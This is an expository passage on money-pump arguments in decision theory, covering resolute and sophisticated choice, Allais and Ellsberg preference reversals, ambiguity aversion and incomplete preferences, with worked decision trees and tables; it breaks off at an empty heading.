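Mark Machina's example of a mother with one treat and two children seems to count against the principle. She doesn't mind whether Abigail or Benjamin gets the treat, but she would rather toss a coin than just give it to one of them. After the coin comes up for Abigail, she prefers to give it to Abigail. Benjamin could still have the treat, so the past seems to matter to her choice. Gustafsson replies that the mother cares about fairness, and that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly. The outcomes she can still reach therefore already include what matters about the toss.

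A resolute agent could similarly say that keeping A according to plan is a different outcome from just keeping A. Gustafsson thinks a plan cannot matter in the way fairness does. The agent already preferred C to A when it made the plan, so merely having made the plan gives it no reason to refuse C.

### Acting against a preference

In the version of resolute choice that Gustafsson attributes to Gauthier and Buchak, the agent refuses C while still preferring it. Gauthier defends this on the grounds that the agent does better by following the plan than it would have done without one. In the upfront pump, it gets A instead of A−. Gustafsson answers, as Michael Bratman had, that this comparison no longer applies by the third offer, because the alternative to following the plan is then C, which the agent prefers.

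According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice, Gauthier and McClennen reply that being rational means deliberating in whatever way best serves one's concerns, which may not mean picking the best action every time. An agent that keeps to its plans avoids the payments it would make to the trader if it decided afresh at every offer. On their view, refusing C is rational because it is part of the better way of deliberating.

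This view has an awkward consequence in Gregory Kavka's *toxin puzzle*. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make you painfully ill for a day. You don't have to drink it to get the money. People who expect to decide again in the afternoon know that they won't drink it, so they can't form the intention. Resolute people can form it and get the money, but then they have to drink the toxin when they have nothing left to gain from it. Gauthier and McClennen accept that drinking it is rationally required, which many philosophers find implausible.

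Resoluteness looks more attractive in Warren Quinn's example of the self-torturer, who wears a device that delivers an electric current at settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the wearer is offered $10,000 to move up one setting, but can never permanently go back down. The wearer can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so always prefers to take the money and move up. But the highest settings are excruciating, and the wearer would rather be at 0 with no money than at 1,000 with $10 million. These preferences form a cycle. Bratman argues that a rational person would plan to stop at some setting and stick to the plan, because they would later regret abandoning it.

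Philosophers widely agree that the self-torturer should stop somewhere, but this does not show that plans have the authority Bratman gives them. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman argue that the self-torturer only has to stop in good time, with or without a plan.

### Changing the preference

McClennen explains resoluteness differently. As Rabinowicz describes his account, adopting a plan changes what the agent later judges worth choosing. An agent that has planned to keep A would prefer A to C by the time the trader offers C, so it could keep to the plan without acting against its preferences.

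Gustafsson thinks this concedes his point, as it does whenever an agent revises its preferences to keep its money. He also argues that the agent no longer faces the original pump, because it could refuse the first offer with or without changing its preferences, and the tree shows only one way to refuse. If we add the missing option, we can also suppose that changing one's preferences has a cost. If that cost is high enough, the agent will keep its preferences and pay the trader after all.

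Rabinowicz had already rejected the idea that resolute choice adds an option to the tree. He writes that a resolute agent "is not a robot". It faces a new decision at each offer and could still leave the plan. He seems right about an agent that has to decide each time. Gustafsson's objection is stronger against an agent whose preferences have already changed, because such an agent no longer has a temptation to resist.

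Rabinowicz nevertheless denies that rationality requires resoluteness. He sees resoluteness as a form of self-control, which people have to different degrees, usually find easier over short periods, and can improve with training. It is good to have, but an agent that lacks it can still be rational at every moment, because whether a decision is rational depends on the agent's beliefs and values when it makes that decision.

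He compares such an agent to a married couple who own things jointly but trade separately. Of three goods, the wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband prefers z to y. A trader can let the wife swap x for y, then the husband swap y for z, then the wife swap z for x, and collect a fee each time. Neither spouse has cyclic preferences, and each trade is rational for the person who makes it, though we might wish that they coordinated better. The comparison has the same weakness as Hedden's comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma, since the spouses disagree with each other.

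Rabinowicz proposes that agents should consider only the plans they expect to carry out, an approach he calls *wise choice*. An agent with enough self-control could then plan to keep A, while one that knows it would give in to the offer of C should choose as a sophisticated agent does.

### Avoiding results one would not have picked

The philosopher Arif Ahmed has proposed a less demanding policy called *self-regulation*. At each offer, the agent considers all the results its available plans could bring, and which of them it would pick if it could choose directly. It then avoids, if it can, any move that it could rationally follow up in a way that leads to a result it would not pick. In the upfront pump, it would not pick A− while A is available, so it refuses the first offer. It then ends up with B or C, either of which it might have picked from the whole set. Unlike an agent that has resolved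 to keep A, it does not have to resist the offer of C.

Gustafsson replies that the backward-induction argument for paying still applies to this agent. Ahmed answers that self-regulating agents avoid exploitation even if they are irrational. Gustafsson considers this irrelevant because he is asking whether cyclic preferences are rational. But it matters if the question is whether a trader can take the agent's money, since the trader needs a different pump against a self-regulating agent.

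Gustafsson constructs one using gambles. The agent's cyclic preferences must be strong enough that it would pay two fees to act on them, so it prefers C−− to A, A−− to B and B−− to C, where each minus sign stands for one fee. The gambles depend on which of three equally likely outcomes occurs. The agent holds gamble G, and the table shows what it would receive in each outcome from G, from G minus a fee, and from a second gamble H.

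| Gamble | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | A | B | C |
| G− | A− | B− | C− |
| H | C−− | A−− | B−− |

All three gambles give the agent a one-third chance of each good. The only difference is the number of fees. G has none, G− has one and H has two, so the agent prefers G to G− and G− to H.

1. Before the result is known, the trader offers G− for G. Accepting would simply mean paying a fee.
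2. If the agent refuses, chance determines whether it receives A, B or C. The trader then offers C−− for A, A−− for B, or B−− for C. The agent would accept in every case, because it prefers the new good even with two fees.
3. Refusing the first offer therefore amounts to choosing H. The agent prefers G− to H, so it accepts the first offer and pays.

Self-regulation doesn't prevent the loss. It forbids moves that lead to an outcome the agent would not have chosen at the outset, but only when the agent can avoid such moves. Here the agent can't avoid them, because accepting the first offer leads to G− and refusing leads to H, and it prefers G to both. After chance has produced a result, the agent has only two goods to compare, so self-regulation gives it no reason to turn down the one it prefers.

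A resolute agent would not pay for G−. It would rule out G− when it compared all its plans at the start, and could then keep to a plan of refusing every trade.

Gustafsson's pump assumes that the agent ranks gambles by their overall chances of each outcome. This is a modest assumption, because H gives the same chances of the same goods as G, minus two fees. An agent that instead compared G and H one result at a time would prefer what H gives in every case, so it would prefer H to G, refuse the first offer and end up with H. Gustafsson also points out that the two ways of comparing the gambles contradict each other, so an agent that accepted both could not have these cyclic preferences.

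### Contracts and other ways of binding oneself

Resolute agents can still change their minds, but people sometimes make it impossible or expensive to do so. Odysseus had his companions tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more ordinary example of a retirement scheme that takes part of each month's pay and charges a penalty for early withdrawals.

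A penalty would also stop the upfront pump. Suppose that before the trader arrives, the agent signs a contract to pay a friend $100 if it accepts C, and that it would not pay that much to get C instead of A. At the third offer, it would now keep A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and A, and the agent prefers A. The first is then a choice between A− and A, so the agent refuses to pay. It keeps A by ordinary backward induction, without acting against its preferences.

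The contract works by changing the decision tree, which a resolution doesn't do. A fixed program would have the same effect if it took over the agent's trading and the agent couldn't alter it afterwards. Gustafsson argues that such devices therefore don't protect the agent in the original pump, where it has no contract to sign. They may also cost money. If the friend charges ten cents for the contract and the trader's fee is a dollar, the agent saves ninety cents by signing, but it has still paid the friend ten cents for something it could have kept for free.

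### Computing a plan

Resolute choice can also be hard to compute. One way to carry it out is to compare all possible plans at the start, choose the best one and never revise it, but when chance is involved there are soon too many plans to compare. If someone tosses a coin before each of three yes-or-no decisions, and each decision can depend on all the tosses so far, there are 14 situations to plan for and 2¹⁴, or 16,384, plans. With ten decisions there are 2²⁰⁴⁶. Backward induction avoids this by solving each part of the tree separately, but that works only if the right choice in each part doesn't depend on the rest of the tree, and resolute choice doesn't assume this.

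Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, proposed some workable procedures for resolute choice by people whose attitudes to uncertainty don't fit expected utility theory. He did not design them for cyclic preferences. He treats a person at each decision as a separate self with its own preferences. The selves all aim to avoid *dominated* plans. A plan is dominated if some other plan does at least as well whatever happens and better in some cases.

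In the least demanding procedure, which Jaffray calls *justifiable choice*, each self considers only moves that belong to at least one undominated plan, and the agent uses backward induction to choose among them. The agent will never pay a fee just to return to an earlier position, because refusing would leave it with the same opportunities and more money. Applied to the upfront pump, this procedure would remove A−, since A is the same thing without the fee, and the agent would end up with B. However, the procedure doesn't rule out every dominated plan. In Jaffray's example, each move belongs to some undominated plan, but the moves together form a dominated one.

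His stronger procedure guarantees an undominated plan. It assigns a weight to each possible event, finds the plan with the highest weighted gain, and repeats this with other weights to build a list of undominated plans. It then works backwards through the tree. At each decision, the current self picks the plan it likes best from those on the list that fit with a choice already made for a later self.

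A self may have to accept a plan that it likes much less than another available plan. Jaffray thinks it is unrealistic to expect unlimited cooperation, so he also considers selves that will give up no more than a fixed amount, measured by their own preferences. With that limit, the procedure can fail, because every undominated plan it finds may be unacceptable to at least one self.

### Settling everything in advance, or remembering past trades

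The blog post *On Money-Pump Arguments* defends *updateless* agents, which decide in advance what to do in every situation they might face. They choose the policy that is best for the whole tree and follow it even when another choice would look better at the time, which violates Decision-Tree Separability. The post argues that this principle is wrong because agents have to reject it to succeed in some decision problems. It also argues that Gustafsson's cases against foresight and resoluteness both depend on the principle.

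The toxin puzzle is a problem of this kind, since an agent that could settle its policy in advance would get the million dollars. But the post doesn't answer Gustafsson's argument that the agent's preference for C already reflects everything the agent cares about. An updateless agent with cyclic preferences also needs something like the forgiving rule before it has a policy to follow.

Other forum writers suggest that an agent only has to remember its past trades and refuse any trade that would complete a pump. In the standard pump, an agent holding B would remember that it once had A and would refuse to pay to get A back. If it also looked ahead, it would see that trading would leave it with B, so it would refuse the first trade and keep A. In the upfront pump, the trader asks for payment before the agent has made any trades to remember, so the agent needs a broader rule against paying for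 anything that it has or used to have.

With the broader rule, the agent pays nothing in any of the three pumps, but it ends up with B, which it likes less than A, against the persistent trader and in the upfront pump. A milder rule would have the agent keep to a plan unless it prefers to leave it. That rule can help agents that cannot compare two options, but it would not help this agent keep A, because the agent prefers C when the last offer comes.

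A rule against buying things back can also prevent sensible purchases. Someone who sold a tent in the spring may need one in the summer and be glad to pay more for it than they received. An agent could protect itself more simply by never trading. It would keep A in all three pumps, but it would miss the free swap of A for C that the sophisticated agent makes in the standard pump.

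## Can agents that dislike risk or ambiguity be made to pay to avoid information?

Even an agent without cyclic preferences can end up paying for something it could have kept for free. This can happen if it prefers X to Y now but knows that it will stop preferring X no matter what it learns next. Some kinds of risk aversion produce such preference reversals, and so does a dislike of betting on things with unknown probabilities.

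### Paying to avoid a later offer

Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, because they don't want to risk getting nothing. They also prefer a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because either lottery could leave them with nothing and the first has the bigger prize. Gustafsson uses this pair of choices, a simpler variant of a pair that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953.

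These preferences violate the *independence axiom*. Roughly, the axiom requires that an agent's preference between two options stays the same when we mix the same chance of a third outcome into both. Here we mix in a one-in-three chance of getting nothing. The sure million then becomes a two-in-three chance of $1 million, and the one-in-two gamble becomes a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Independence is one of the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which requires agents to rank options by the average utility of their outcomes, weighted by probability.

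Ordinary risk aversion doesn't violate the axiom. Someone may choose the sure million because a second and third million would matter much less than the first. If u is their utility function, with u($0) = 0, this choice implies u($1M) > ½u($3M). Multiplying both sides by two thirds gives ⅔u($1M) > ⅓u($3M), so they must also prefer the two-in-three chance of $1 million to the one-in-three chance of $3 million. The violation arises only when the agent gives certainty a special value.

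This example of Gustafsson's pump for such an agent adds a die and a $100 fee to make it concrete. The agent holds a ticket with a one-in-three chance of $3 million. Someone will roll a die, and on a five or six the ticket pays nothing. On any other number, a coin toss decides whether it pays $3 million. Before the roll, the agent can pay the trader $100 to make no further offers. If the agent refuses and the die shows one to four, the trader will offer to buy the ticket for $1 million before the coin toss.

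1. If the die showed one to four, the agent would take the million, since it prefers that to a one-in-two chance of $3 million.
2. Refusing to pay therefore gives the agent a two-in-three chance of $1 million.
3. It prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, even after paying $100, so it pays.

If the agent had refused both offers, it would have ended up with the same ticket and $100 more, whatever the die and the coin showed. It pays because it doesn't want to learn the result of the roll while it can still change its bet. Accepting either offer ends the series, so the argument doesn't depend on how the agent would behave after a mistake.

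The pump works on an agent that strictly prefers the sure million in the first choice and the bigger prize in the second. It doesn't work if the agent is indifferent in one of the two, and Gustafsson needs stronger assumptions to cover that case. The gap matters for the defence of expected utility theory because a theory can avoid such reversals of strict preference, and satisfy the other standard axioms, without being a version of expected utility theory. Gustafsson (2020) describes an artificial example in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*.

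Buchak defends preferences like these in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). In her view, a rational agent may care about a gamble's worst outcomes as well as its average. Gustafsson points out that she also accepts *stochastic dominance*, which forbids preferring a gamble that offers worse chances at every level of outcome. The agent that pays $100 ends up with such a gamble, compared with the one it would have had if it had refused both offers. Buchak replies to exploitation arguments of this kind by appealing to resolute choice, which would let the agent keep its ticket through the roll.

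### Ellsberg's urns

In the die example, the agent knows every probability, but often we don't. Daniel Ellsberg showed in 1961 that people treat known and unknown probabilities differently. His example used two urns of red and black balls. Half the balls in one urn are red, and the proportion in the other is unknown. You can have one of three tickets. The first pays $100 if a ball drawn from the known urn is red, the second if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is red, and the third if a ball drawn from the unknown urn is black.

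Someone who prefers the ticket on the known urn to both of the others is *ambiguity-averse*. No probabilities can explain this preference. The person would have to think that red and black are each less than 50% likely in the unknown urn, although the ball must be one or the other. The preferences still don't form a cycle, because the ticket on the known urn comes first and the other two can tie for second.

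Some people dislike ambiguity so much that they accept worse odds to avoid it. In an experiment with real payments and a nationally representative sample of 708 Americans, Jabarian and Lazarus (2022, *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*) found that 55% preferred a bet with known odds to an ambiguous bet that was always more likely to win. Their design suggests that misunderstanding was not the main reason, and they conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

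In the most popular model of ambiguity aversion, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, the agent considers a range of probabilities and values each bet using the one that is worst for that bet. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, all red or black, and the agent knows only that between 30 and 70 are red. It values a bet that pays $100 on red at $30, because there may be only 30 red balls. It values the same bet on black at $30 too, because there may be only 30 black balls. It values a bet that pays $100 if a fair coin lands heads at $50.

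### News that makes a fair coin ambiguous

Now suppose someone tosses the coin and draws a ball from this urn, out of the agent's sight. They will announce only whether S is true, where S is the proposition that the coin landed heads and the ball is red, or the coin landed tails and the ball is black.

If the share of red balls is p, the chance of heads and red is p/2, and the chance of tails and black is (1 − p)/2. These add up to one half, so S has an even chance of being true whatever p is. If the agent learns that S is true, the chance of heads becomes (p/2) ÷ ½, which is p. If it learns that S is false, the coin landed heads only if the ball is black, so the chance of heads becomes 1 − p. Either way, the agent knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.7, so a bet on the coin is now worth only $30 to it. The chance of red is p in both cases, so the bet on red is still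 worth $30.

| $100 bet | Value before the news | Value if S is true | Value if S is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 50 | 30 | 30 |
| Heads, less $1 | 49 | 29 | 29 |
| Heads, less $2 | 48 | 28 | 28 |
| Red | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Red, plus $1 | 31 | 31 | 31 |

The agent prefers the coin bet now, but it knows that it will stop preferring the bet whatever the announcement is. Philosophers call this widening of a known probability into a range *dilation*.

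An agent with a single probability for red can't have this problem. If it thinks red is 40% likely, it will value the coin bet at $40 if it learns that S is true and $60 if it learns that S is false. These outcomes are equally likely, so the average is the $50 it started with, and the news can't lower the value in both cases.

### A proof that doesn't depend on the model

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, prove that preference reversals also arise under much weaker assumptions than the worst-probability rule. This matters because economists have proposed many other models of ambiguity aversion, and a loss under the worst-probability rule might be a fault of that rule alone.

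In the argument, H and U are any two propositions such that the evidence about U is more ambiguous. The agent prefers betting on H to betting on U, and betting against H to betting against U. Its preferences are transitive, and they are also complete, meaning that for any two bets it either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Both properties still hold after it learns something, and learning doesn't change how it ranks the final outcomes.

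The last assumption about learning, *Learning Elimination*, is that once the agent has ruled out a possibility, it ignores what bets would have paid in that case when comparing them. Elga and Gustafsson illustrate this with a lottery that draws a number from 1 to 500. Someone who learns that the number was either 5 or 18 can compare two tickets by looking only at what they pay on those numbers. Ignoring the other payouts seems just as reasonable when the evidence about the number is ambiguous.

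Let S again be the proposition that H is true if and only if U is true. The proof goes as follows.

1. If S is true, a bet on H and a bet on U pay the same. After learning S, the agent is therefore indifferent between them. It is also indifferent between the bets against H and against U.
2. If S is false, exactly one of H and U is true. A bet on H then pays the same as a bet against U, and a bet on U pays the same as a bet against H.
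3. Suppose that after learning that S is false, the agent would not prefer the bet on H to the bet on U. It prefers the bet on H now, but it would stop preferring it whatever it learned. This is a preference reversal.
4. Suppose instead that it would still prefer the bet on H to the bet on U. By step 2, it would then prefer the bet against U to the bet against H. At the moment it has the opposite preference, and if it learned S it would be indifferent. This is a preference reversal between the two bets against.

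Either way there is a reversal. The agent must also regard both announcements as possible, which its preferences guarantee. If it were sure of S, it would be indifferent between the bets on H and U. If it were sure that S was false and preferred the bet on H to the bet on U, it would also prefer the bet against U to the bet against H, which contradicts its other preference.

The proof also covers agents that like ambiguity, with H and U exchanged. Suppose such an agent values each bet using the highest probability of winning in that bet's range. The bet on red is worth $70 to it and the coin bet $50, but after either announcement both are worth $70. The agent prefers the bet on red now but knows it will be indifferent after the announcement.

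### Two ways to charge for a reversal

Elga and Gustafsson turn the reversal into a loss with two decision trees, one for sophisticated agents and one for myopic and naive agents. In the first tree, the agent holds the coin bet less $1. The trader offers to cancel the announcement for another dollar. If the agent refuses, it will hear whether S is true, and the trader will then offer to swap the bet on red for what the agent holds. A sophisticated agent reasons as follows.

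1. After either announcement, the coin bet less $1 would be worth $29 and the bet on red $30, so it would swap.
2. Refusing to pay therefore means ending up with the bet on red, which it currently values at $30. Paying leaves it with the coin bet less $2, which it values at $48.
3. It pays.

By turning down both offers, the agent could have kept the coin bet less $1. Instead it ends up a dollar poorer than that, whatever the coin and the ball turn out to be. With these numbers, it would pay any fee below $19 to prevent the announcement. The coin bet starts out $1 short so that the agent will prefer to swap after the news. Without that deduction, the two bets would then tie, and the agent couldn't predict that it would swap.

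As in the upfront pump, the agent only has to trust its own rationality at points it can reach without making a mistake. The test is also fair, because the trader makes the same offer after either announcement and so doesn't profit by knowing more than the agent.

In the second tree, agents that don't predict their own choices lose money. The agent starts with the bet on red plus $1, worth $31. The trader offers to swap this for the coin bet less $1, worth $49. A myopic agent accepts because it prefers the new bet. A naive agent accepts because the best available plan starts with this trade. After the announcement, the trader offers the plain bet on red. The naive agent had planned to accept this offer only if S was true, when the two bets pay the same and swapping saves it a dollar. But after either announcement, the coin bet less $1 is worth $29 and the bet on red is worth $30, so both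 agents swap again. They end up with the bet on red but without the extra dollar. With a larger starting bonus, the trader could take almost $19 this way.

A sophisticated agent would refuse the first trade here because it would foresee ending up with the plain bet on red. A myopic agent would refuse to pay in the first tree. It would then swap the coin bet for the bet on red, but this is not a sure loss, since the ball may be red when the coin lands tails. A trader therefore has to know how the agent chooses, as with the pumps for cyclic preferences.

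The independence violation is also a preference reversal. Before the die roll, the agent prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million. After a roll of one to four, it prefers the $1 million, and after a five or six, both tickets are worthless. The same two trees can therefore be used against it, whatever its attitude to ambiguity.

### Was looking ahead supposed to be an escape?

Earlier papers had reached related results. Seidenfeld's *Decision Theory Without "Independence" or Without "Ordering"* (1988) examined agents that rank all their options but violate independence. As Elga and Gustafsson summarise the result, such agents can make a series of choices that leaves them with a lottery they ranked below something they could have secured. The result relies on lotteries with known probabilities and on a strong form of backward induction. Machina (1989) showed that violating independence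 can lead an agent to follow a plan that does worse, whatever happens, than another available plan.

In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) made a similar case against ambiguity aversion, but thought that sophisticated agents avoid dominated choices. Their example uses an urn with 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. An agent that judges each bet by its lowest possible chance of winning values a $10 bet on "red or yellow" at $6.67, since 80 of the 120 balls win. It values a $10 bet on "black or yellow" at $3.33, since there may be no yellow balls. It would reverse this preference if it learned that the ball was not yellow, because black would still have at least a one-in-three chance, while red might have none.

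A naive agent may pay a small fee to start on a plan to bet on "red or yellow", then learn that the ball isn't yellow and switch to black. It ends up with the "black or yellow" bet, which it could have had without the fee. The sophisticated agent foresees the switch, so it prefers not to hear whether the ball is yellow. Al-Najjar and Weinstein consider this irrational as well, and compare the agent to a statistician who chooses not to look at some of the data.

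In their example, the agent can avoid the news for free, so it gets the bet it wanted and loses nothing. Al-Najjar and Weinstein mention agents that would pay to avoid evidence, but they don't conclude that sophisticated agents can be money-pumped. Yet if avoiding the news costs a dollar, the agent ends up with "red or yellow" minus a dollar, when it could have had the same bet for free by listening and not switching. Elga and Gustafsson's first tree has this structure, and their proof shows that the result doesn't depend on the urn or on the worst-probability rule.

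### Is the agent avoiding information or avoiding its own later choice?

In *Two out of three ain't bad*, Marciano Siniscalchi, an economist who defends sophisticated choice under ambiguity, denies that these agents dislike information. He argues that an agent that avoids information learns less but also makes sure that it will carry out the choice it now prefers. An agent that could commit in advance would never reject free information, because it could commit to ignoring it.

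We can measure both effects in the coin example. Suppose the agent holds the coin bet less $1 and can bind itself in advance. Like the naive agent, it would plan to swap for the bet on red if S is true, which saves it a dollar, and keep the coin bet if S is false. It pays the dollar only half the time, so the plan is worth $49.50. That is 50 cents more than holding the bet without the news, so the news is worth 50 cents to an agent that can commit. If the agent can't bind itself, it will swap after either announcement, an outcome it values at $30 beforehand. The lack of commitment therefore costs it $19.50.

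There is some evidence that people behave in a similar way. Kops and Pasichnichenko (2020), in *A Test of Information Aversion*, found that truthful and unambiguous information can have negative value for people, and that this is associated with ambiguity aversion. In *Testing negative value of information and ambiguity aversion*, they report that this happens when the information prevents people from hedging, so that they can no longer hold a bet with a known overall chance of winning.

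This does not settle whether the payment is rational. Siniscalchi holds that rational preferences must not lead to strictly dominated choices, and he rejects naive choice for this reason. Elga and Gustafsson's result poses a difficulty for his view, because their sophisticated agent also ends up worse off in every case than it would have been under another plan. He could reply that the agent would not have carried out that plan. He approves of Robert Strotz's advice to pick the best plan among those one will actually follow.

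For cyclic preferences, Gustafsson replied that the agent's successive stages all want the same things, so nothing outside the agent keeps it from the better plan. That reply is weaker here because the ambiguity-averse agent ranks the two bets differently before and after the news, so its earlier and later stages disagree. But both stages have the same tastes and the later one knows more, so it is odd for the earlier stage to pay to keep the later one ignorant.

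Al-Najjar and Weinstein make a related point about smokers who flush away their cigarettes. A smoker can't reason away a craving, but someone who sees that their way of handling uncertainty leads to trouble can adopt another. Siniscalchi replies that the agent should have as much time as it wants to reconsider. If its preferences don't change, he thinks calling them irrational only expresses the critic's own taste.

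### Which assumptions can a defender reject?

Siniscalchi says that a theory can do only two of three things: allow every attitude to ambiguity, make choices depend only on what is still possible, and have agents carry out the plans they judged best at the start. He gives up the third, which leaves his agents open to the first pump.

Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff give up the second, and with it Learning Elimination. Their agents update their beliefs in whatever way keeps them to the original plan. In the coin example, an agent that had planned to keep the coin bet if S is false could then stop considering the possibility of more than 50 red balls. The chance of heads would be at least one half, so the coin bet less $1 would be worth $49 and the bet on red $30. The agent would keep the coin bet and have no reason to pay to avoid the news.

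A drawback of this approach is that choices can depend on things that no longer matter. Al-Najjar and Weinstein illustrate this with their urn of 120 balls. The agent will learn whether the ball is yellow, and if it isn't, it will bet $10 on black or red. Beforehand, it can pay to receive $10 if the ball is yellow. At a price of $3, it pays and plans to bet on red, because "red or yellow" less $3 is worth $3.67, while betting on black without paying is worth $3.33. At a price of $4, it doesn't pay and plans to bet on black. Suppose the ball isn't yellow. The agent bets on red if it bought the yellow prize and on black if it didn't, although that prize is now worthless and the agent has learned the same thing in both cases.

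Siniscalchi doesn't find this example compelling, because Hanany and Klibanoff intended past choices to matter, but he shares some of the misgivings. Their approach works much like resolute choice, except that the agent adjusts its beliefs to fit the plan and so never has to act against a preference.

Another way to avoid the problem is to limit what the agent can learn. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider describe the conditions under which an agent that uses the worst probability never wants to leave its plan. With the urn of 120 balls, learning whether the ball is black is harmless, because if it isn't, red and yellow are as ambiguous as before. Learning whether it is yellow causes the reversal, so their theory doesn't cover that case. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should specify what to do with any information one might receive. The restriction also doesn't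 protect the agent from a trader who can choose what to announce.

A smaller group of agents escapes the pump because they care about ambiguity only when two bets are otherwise equal. They wouldn't pay even a cent to avoid ambiguity, so no fee is small enough for the pump to work. Elga and Gustafsson don't count these agents as sensitive to ambiguity, since such agents can behave exactly like agents that maximise expected utility.

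Finally, a defender can reject completeness. Isaac Levi and Truman Bewley developed theories in which an agent facing ambiguous evidence may neither prefer one bet to another nor be indifferent between them. If such an agent learned that S was false, it might be unable to rank the coin bet and the bet on red, because each would have a chance of winning between 0.3 and 0.7. The proof would then fail at step 3, because the agent could fail to prefer the coin bet without considering the bet on red at least as good. It might keep the coin bet less $1 or swap it, and it couldn't predict which.

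## Can an agent be exploited because it cannot compare two options?

An agent that cannot rank two bets may have no reason to pay to avoid information, but it could still lose money because it cannot compare options. It might swap one option for another, then swap that for a worse version of the first, without ever acting against a preference.

### A fee that doesn't settle the choice

Suppose you can have an apple or an orange and prefer neither. If you are indifferent, a five-cent fee on the apple will make you choose the orange. But if you find the two hard to compare, the fee may leave you as undecided as before. Gustafsson calls this a *preferential gap*.

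Let X ≿ Y mean that the agent likes X at least as much as Y. An agent is indifferent if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X, and has a gap, written X ∥ Y, if neither holds. The completeness axiom of expected utility theory rules out gaps. If A is the apple, A− the apple with the fee and B the orange, the preferences are

A ≻ A−, A ∥ B, A− ∥ B.

The difference between gaps and indifference would hardly matter without this insensitivity to fees. Gustafsson points out that relabelling every indifference of an expected-utility maximiser as a gap would make the agent no easier to exploit. He also assumes that gaps are symmetrical, so if some fee on the apple leaves you undecided, some fee on the orange does too.

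An agent may be unable to compare even ordinary options such as drinks. In an example of Robert Aumann's, you prefer cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is likely, and prefer the lottery if coffee is unlikely. You need not switch at an exact probability, and over a range of probabilities you may be unable to say which you prefer.

Choices alone may not reveal that someone cannot compare two options, because a person who has to pick will pick something. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that forced choices between incomparable options can make a fully rational person look less than rational. Insensitivity to a fee is better evidence of incomparability, but only if we assume that the person is otherwise rational. Someone could instead be indifferent between A and B, and between B and A− (A minus the fee),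 while preferring A to A−, which violates transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out which rationality conditions the inference needs. They suggest that this pattern is a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete.

### Losing five cents by accident

The simplest pump for gaps, which Gustafsson credits to Ruth Chang, has two steps. You hold the apple, and a trader offers you the orange for it. If you accept, the trader offers to swap the apple back for the orange and five cents. You may accept both trades, because you don't prefer the apple to the orange, and you don't prefer the orange to the apple minus five cents. If you do, you end up with the apple you started with and five cents less.

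But you could have refused either trade. A pump is *forcing* if rationality requires the agent to go along at every step. It is *non-forcing* if no step is irrational but at least one is optional. The upfront pump for cyclic preferences is forcing, while this one, the Single-Souring Money Pump, is non-forcing.

Gustafsson considers non-forcing pumps an implausible way to exploit people. You might keep the orange, and then the trader has only swapped an orange for an apple, which may not be what the trader wanted. But a trader who values the two fruits equally loses nothing by trying. If you tossed a coin whenever you were undecided, you would pay in a quarter of the series, so a hundred series would earn the trader $1.25 on average, though no single payment is certain.

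### Which of the two trades was the mistake?

Gustafsson wants to show that gaps are irrational, so he needs a pump that forces the agent to pay. He argues that accepting both trades was irrational as a series, since you knew in advance that you would end up with A− when you could have had A. His *Principle of Rational Decomposition* holds that if your beliefs and preferences are rational, an irrational series must contain an irrational choice. Otherwise you would have broken a requirement of rationality without doing so at any particular moment.

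He argues that the first trade must have been the mistake, because the second wasn't. By then you could no longer keep the apple for free, and you had no preference between the remaining options. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you will in fact do afterwards, though it may depend on what you expect to do. Accepting the orange was therefore irrational even if you would have kept the orange. In general, you should avoid a step that might leave you with a soured version of what you have and can't lead to anything you prefer to it.

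Rabinowicz offered a counterexample to the decomposition principle. Suppose you are undecided between two complete rankings. The first puts the orange above the apple and the apple above the apple with the fee, while the second puts the orange last. Trading the apple for the orange is an improvement on the first ranking, and trading the orange for the apple with the fee is an improvement on the second, but the two trades together leave you worse off on both. The series is irrational, although neither trade seems to be. Gustafsson answers that a rule against the whole series is of no practical use if it never changes what you should do at any given moment.

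This precaution protects you in the two-step pump, because you refuse the orange and keep the apple. But a trader can exploit the precaution. In Gustafsson's *Precaution Money Pump*, you hold the apple and reason backwards, and the trader makes up to four offers for it, leaving as soon as you accept one. With five-cent fees, the offers are the apple less five cents, the apple less ten cents, the orange, and the orange less five cents.

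1. At the fourth offer, you would be choosing between the apple and the orange less five cents. You might take either.
2. At the third offer, you could take the orange for free. Refusing might leave you with the orange less five cents, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to the orange, so you would accept.
3. At the second offer, you would therefore be choosing between the apple less ten cents and the orange. You might take either.
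4. At the first offer, you can have the apple less five cents. Refusing might leave you with the apple less ten cents, and you don't prefer the orange to what you can have now, so you pay.

You could have kept the apple for free by refusing all four offers. Gustafsson's argument, like the one for the upfront pump, needs no assumption about how you would choose after a mistake. If small fees never settle the choice, however much you have already paid, the trader can also add earlier offers to the series and ask for a large sum at the start.

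The argument is weakest where it has you pay five cents as a precaution. If you know that you always pick the orange when you are undecided, you have no reason to fear ending up with the apple less ten cents, and paying to avoid it seems pointless. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumptions about what you expect to do, so certainty about your later choice doesn't affect it. But then you may have to pay for protection against something you know won't happen. In the upfront pump, an agent with cyclic preferences pays because it would otherwise make a trade that it prefers to make, whereas here you pay because of a later choice that you could just as well make differently.

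### Turning down a certain five dollars

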